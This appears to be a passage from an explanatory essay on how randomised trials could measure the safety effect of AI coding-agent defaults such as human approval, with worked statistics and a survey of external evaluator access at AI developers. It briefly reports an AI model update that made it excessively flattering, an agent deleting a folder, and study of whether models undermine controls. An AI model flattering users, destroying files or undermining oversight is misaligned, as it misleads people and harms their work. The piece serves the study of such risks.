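In a randomised trial, the company could give the new default to a randomly chosen half of its users and keep human approval as the default for the rest. Harder jobs, price cuts, news coverage and any drivers that nobody has thought of would then affect both groups about equally. Correia and colleagues explain that researchers running an experiment assume that randomisation has removed the influence of common causes, instead of assuming that they have measured every one.

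Consider two invented studies, both of which find 50% more incidents after or with a new default. In one, public records show 24 incidents in the year before the change and 36 in the year after. If incidents strike independently, we can divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (36 − 24) ÷ √(36 + 24) = about 1.5

In the other, a randomised trial has ten million sessions in each group, and finds 50 incidents with approval as the default and 75 without it:

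z = (75 − 50) ÷ √(75 + 50) = about 2.2

The usual threshold is 1.96, so only the trial gives a significant result. For the public records, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 150%. For the trial, it runs from a rise of about 5% to one of about 114%. If the true increase were 50%, a study the size of the public-records one would detect it about 34% of the time, and a trial of this size about 61% of the time. To raise the trial's chance of detecting it to 80%, the company would need about 16 million sessions in each group, which would take around six and a half weeks at 5 million sessions a week.

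More data would help the trial much more than the public records. If the records showed 240 incidents before the change and 360 after it, z would be 4.9, but a 50% increase in use or press coverage could explain the entire rise. Neither would explain a difference between the groups in the trial.

A trial can still fail, for example if incidents come in clusters and the formula therefore understates the variance. Doubling the variance would reduce the trial's z from 2.2 to about 1.6. The company should assign users rather than sessions, so that each person has a consistent default, and calculate the uncertainty by user.

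The groups may also differ in how often someone notices an incident. A person who approves every command may spot a deleted file that another user wouldn't miss for weeks, which would make approval look more dangerous than it is. Investigators can reduce this problem by checking random sessions without knowing which group each came from. Having to approve everything may also drive away impatient users, leaving a group that is unusually careful.

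Users can change the default, so the trial measures the effect of offering it, not the effect of running without approval. Suppose the new default raises the share of sessions without approval from 30% to 50% and adds 2.5 incidents per million sessions. Dividing the effect by the difference in use gives

2.5 ÷ 0.2 = 12.5 extra incidents per million sessions that switched because of the default

This figure assumes that the default affects incidents only by changing who approves actions. It doesn't apply to users who would have turned approval off anyway.

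### What developers have published

In Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with its automated check, users chose their own mode. Randomly assigning the initial mode for new users would have removed much of the doubt about whether any difference came from the modes or from the users who chose them. Other developers' accounts of changes and rollbacks illustrate what a randomized trial could add.

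Ezell and colleagues describe an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made it excessively flattering. The update, which OpenAI soon withdrew, combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said the changes had looked beneficial individually but might have caused the problem in combination. A rollback can show that the whole update was responsible, but not which part. To find out, OpenAI could have tested each combination of these three changes on a separate group, which would have required eight groups.

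Logs can sometimes establish a cause without a trial. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned. If a log records an agent deleting a folder, investigators don't need a control group to identify what deleted it. But a few such cases don't show whether changing the default would make deletions more common.

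Developers can also compare models without exposing anyone to the new one. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. For coding agents, the method simulates tool use instead of running commands on live systems. Replaying the same conversations with the old and new models would keep the mix of users and jobs constant, but it wouldn't show how people respond to the new model, so it would miss the harder jobs they give it once they trust it.

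### Rare harms, spillovers and ethics

Even large companies can't run useful trials of very rare harms. Suppose an agent causes a severe accident once in 100 million sessions, and a change doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need roughly 2.4 billion sessions per group, which would produce about 24 accidents in one group and 47 in the other. The invented company would need 18 years to run that many sessions. It could count near misses instead, but only if it had good reason to think the change affects them and severe accidents similarly. For example, a safeguard that blocks careless mistakes might do nothing to stop a determined attacker.

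Effects can also spread from one group to the other. If colleagues share files, an agent running without approval can delete the work of someone who has approval turned on. Suppose the true rates are 5.0 incidents per million with approval as the default and 7.5 without it, but a fifth of the extra incidents happen to people in the approval group:

- approval group: 5.0 + 0.5 = 5.5
- other group: 7.5 − 0.5 = 7.0

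The trial would find a difference of 1.5 instead of 2.5. Assigning whole organisations to one default or the other would prevent most of this, but people within an organisation tend to have similar risks. With 50 users per organisation and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the trial would need about twice as many users:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = about 2

Victims of deepfakes may not use the product, so comparing groups of users could miss nearly all of the harm. An analyst would have to compare cities, countries or platforms instead, but people who make deepfakes can move between platforms.

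Whether a trial is ethical depends on what the company already knows. If it has strong evidence that a safeguard prevents serious harm, withholding it to get a more precise estimate would be hard to justify. If it doesn't know what effect a new default will have, changing the default for everyone is also an experiment, but without a control group. In the invented trial, the new default causes 25 extra incidents. A full rollout would cause 12.5 extra incidents a week, reaching the trial's total in two weeks.

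The company can reduce the harm further:

- If it can't install a safeguard for everyone at once, it can randomise the order in which customers receive it.
- It can keep the existing protection for everyone and add a new one for a random half.
- It can set a rule for stopping early if one group has many more incidents, with a stricter significance threshold because it will check the results several times.

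Consent is harder to obtain because the people whose records a customer stores usually can't agree to take part, even when the customer can. That is a good reason to exclude hospitals and other high-stakes users from a trial that removes a safeguard, even though the trial will then provide little evidence about them.

### Who could run these studies?

The developer is best placed to run a trial because it controls the rollout and keeps the logs. A large customer could also randomise approval settings among its own teams. But with 100,000 sessions a week, it would need about six years to collect 16 million sessions per group, so it would have to study near misses instead. Researchers outside both companies can use public data, as He and colleagues did, but they can't choose who gets a change.

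Developers began giving some outsiders more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Such access could let evaluators examine how the company ran a rollout and check the analysis against the original records.

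Publishing the evidence may be harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

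OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Chief executive Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access.

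Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed access terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. The list doesn't include live user traffic or any control over rollouts. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

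These terms suit a review of OpenAI's tests but not a trial of a deployment practice. Six weeks would also be slightly too short for the hypothetical company to collect its 16 million sessions per group.

An AI company's internal use of its models might be a good place for a randomised comparison of safeguards, because the company can assign them to its own teams and keep full logs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to study whether models try to undermine controls during internal use. Apollo has also argued, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

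Assessors could make a trial more trustworthy without running it themselves. Before it starts, they could approve the analysis plan and keep a copy of each user's group assignment. Afterwards, they could repeat the analysis and review a sample of incidents without knowing which group each came from. The developer would have to agree in advance to let them publish the result even if it was unfavourable. To protect commercial secrets, they could report the invented trial as a 50% increase with an interval from 5% to 114%, and leave out the number of sessions.
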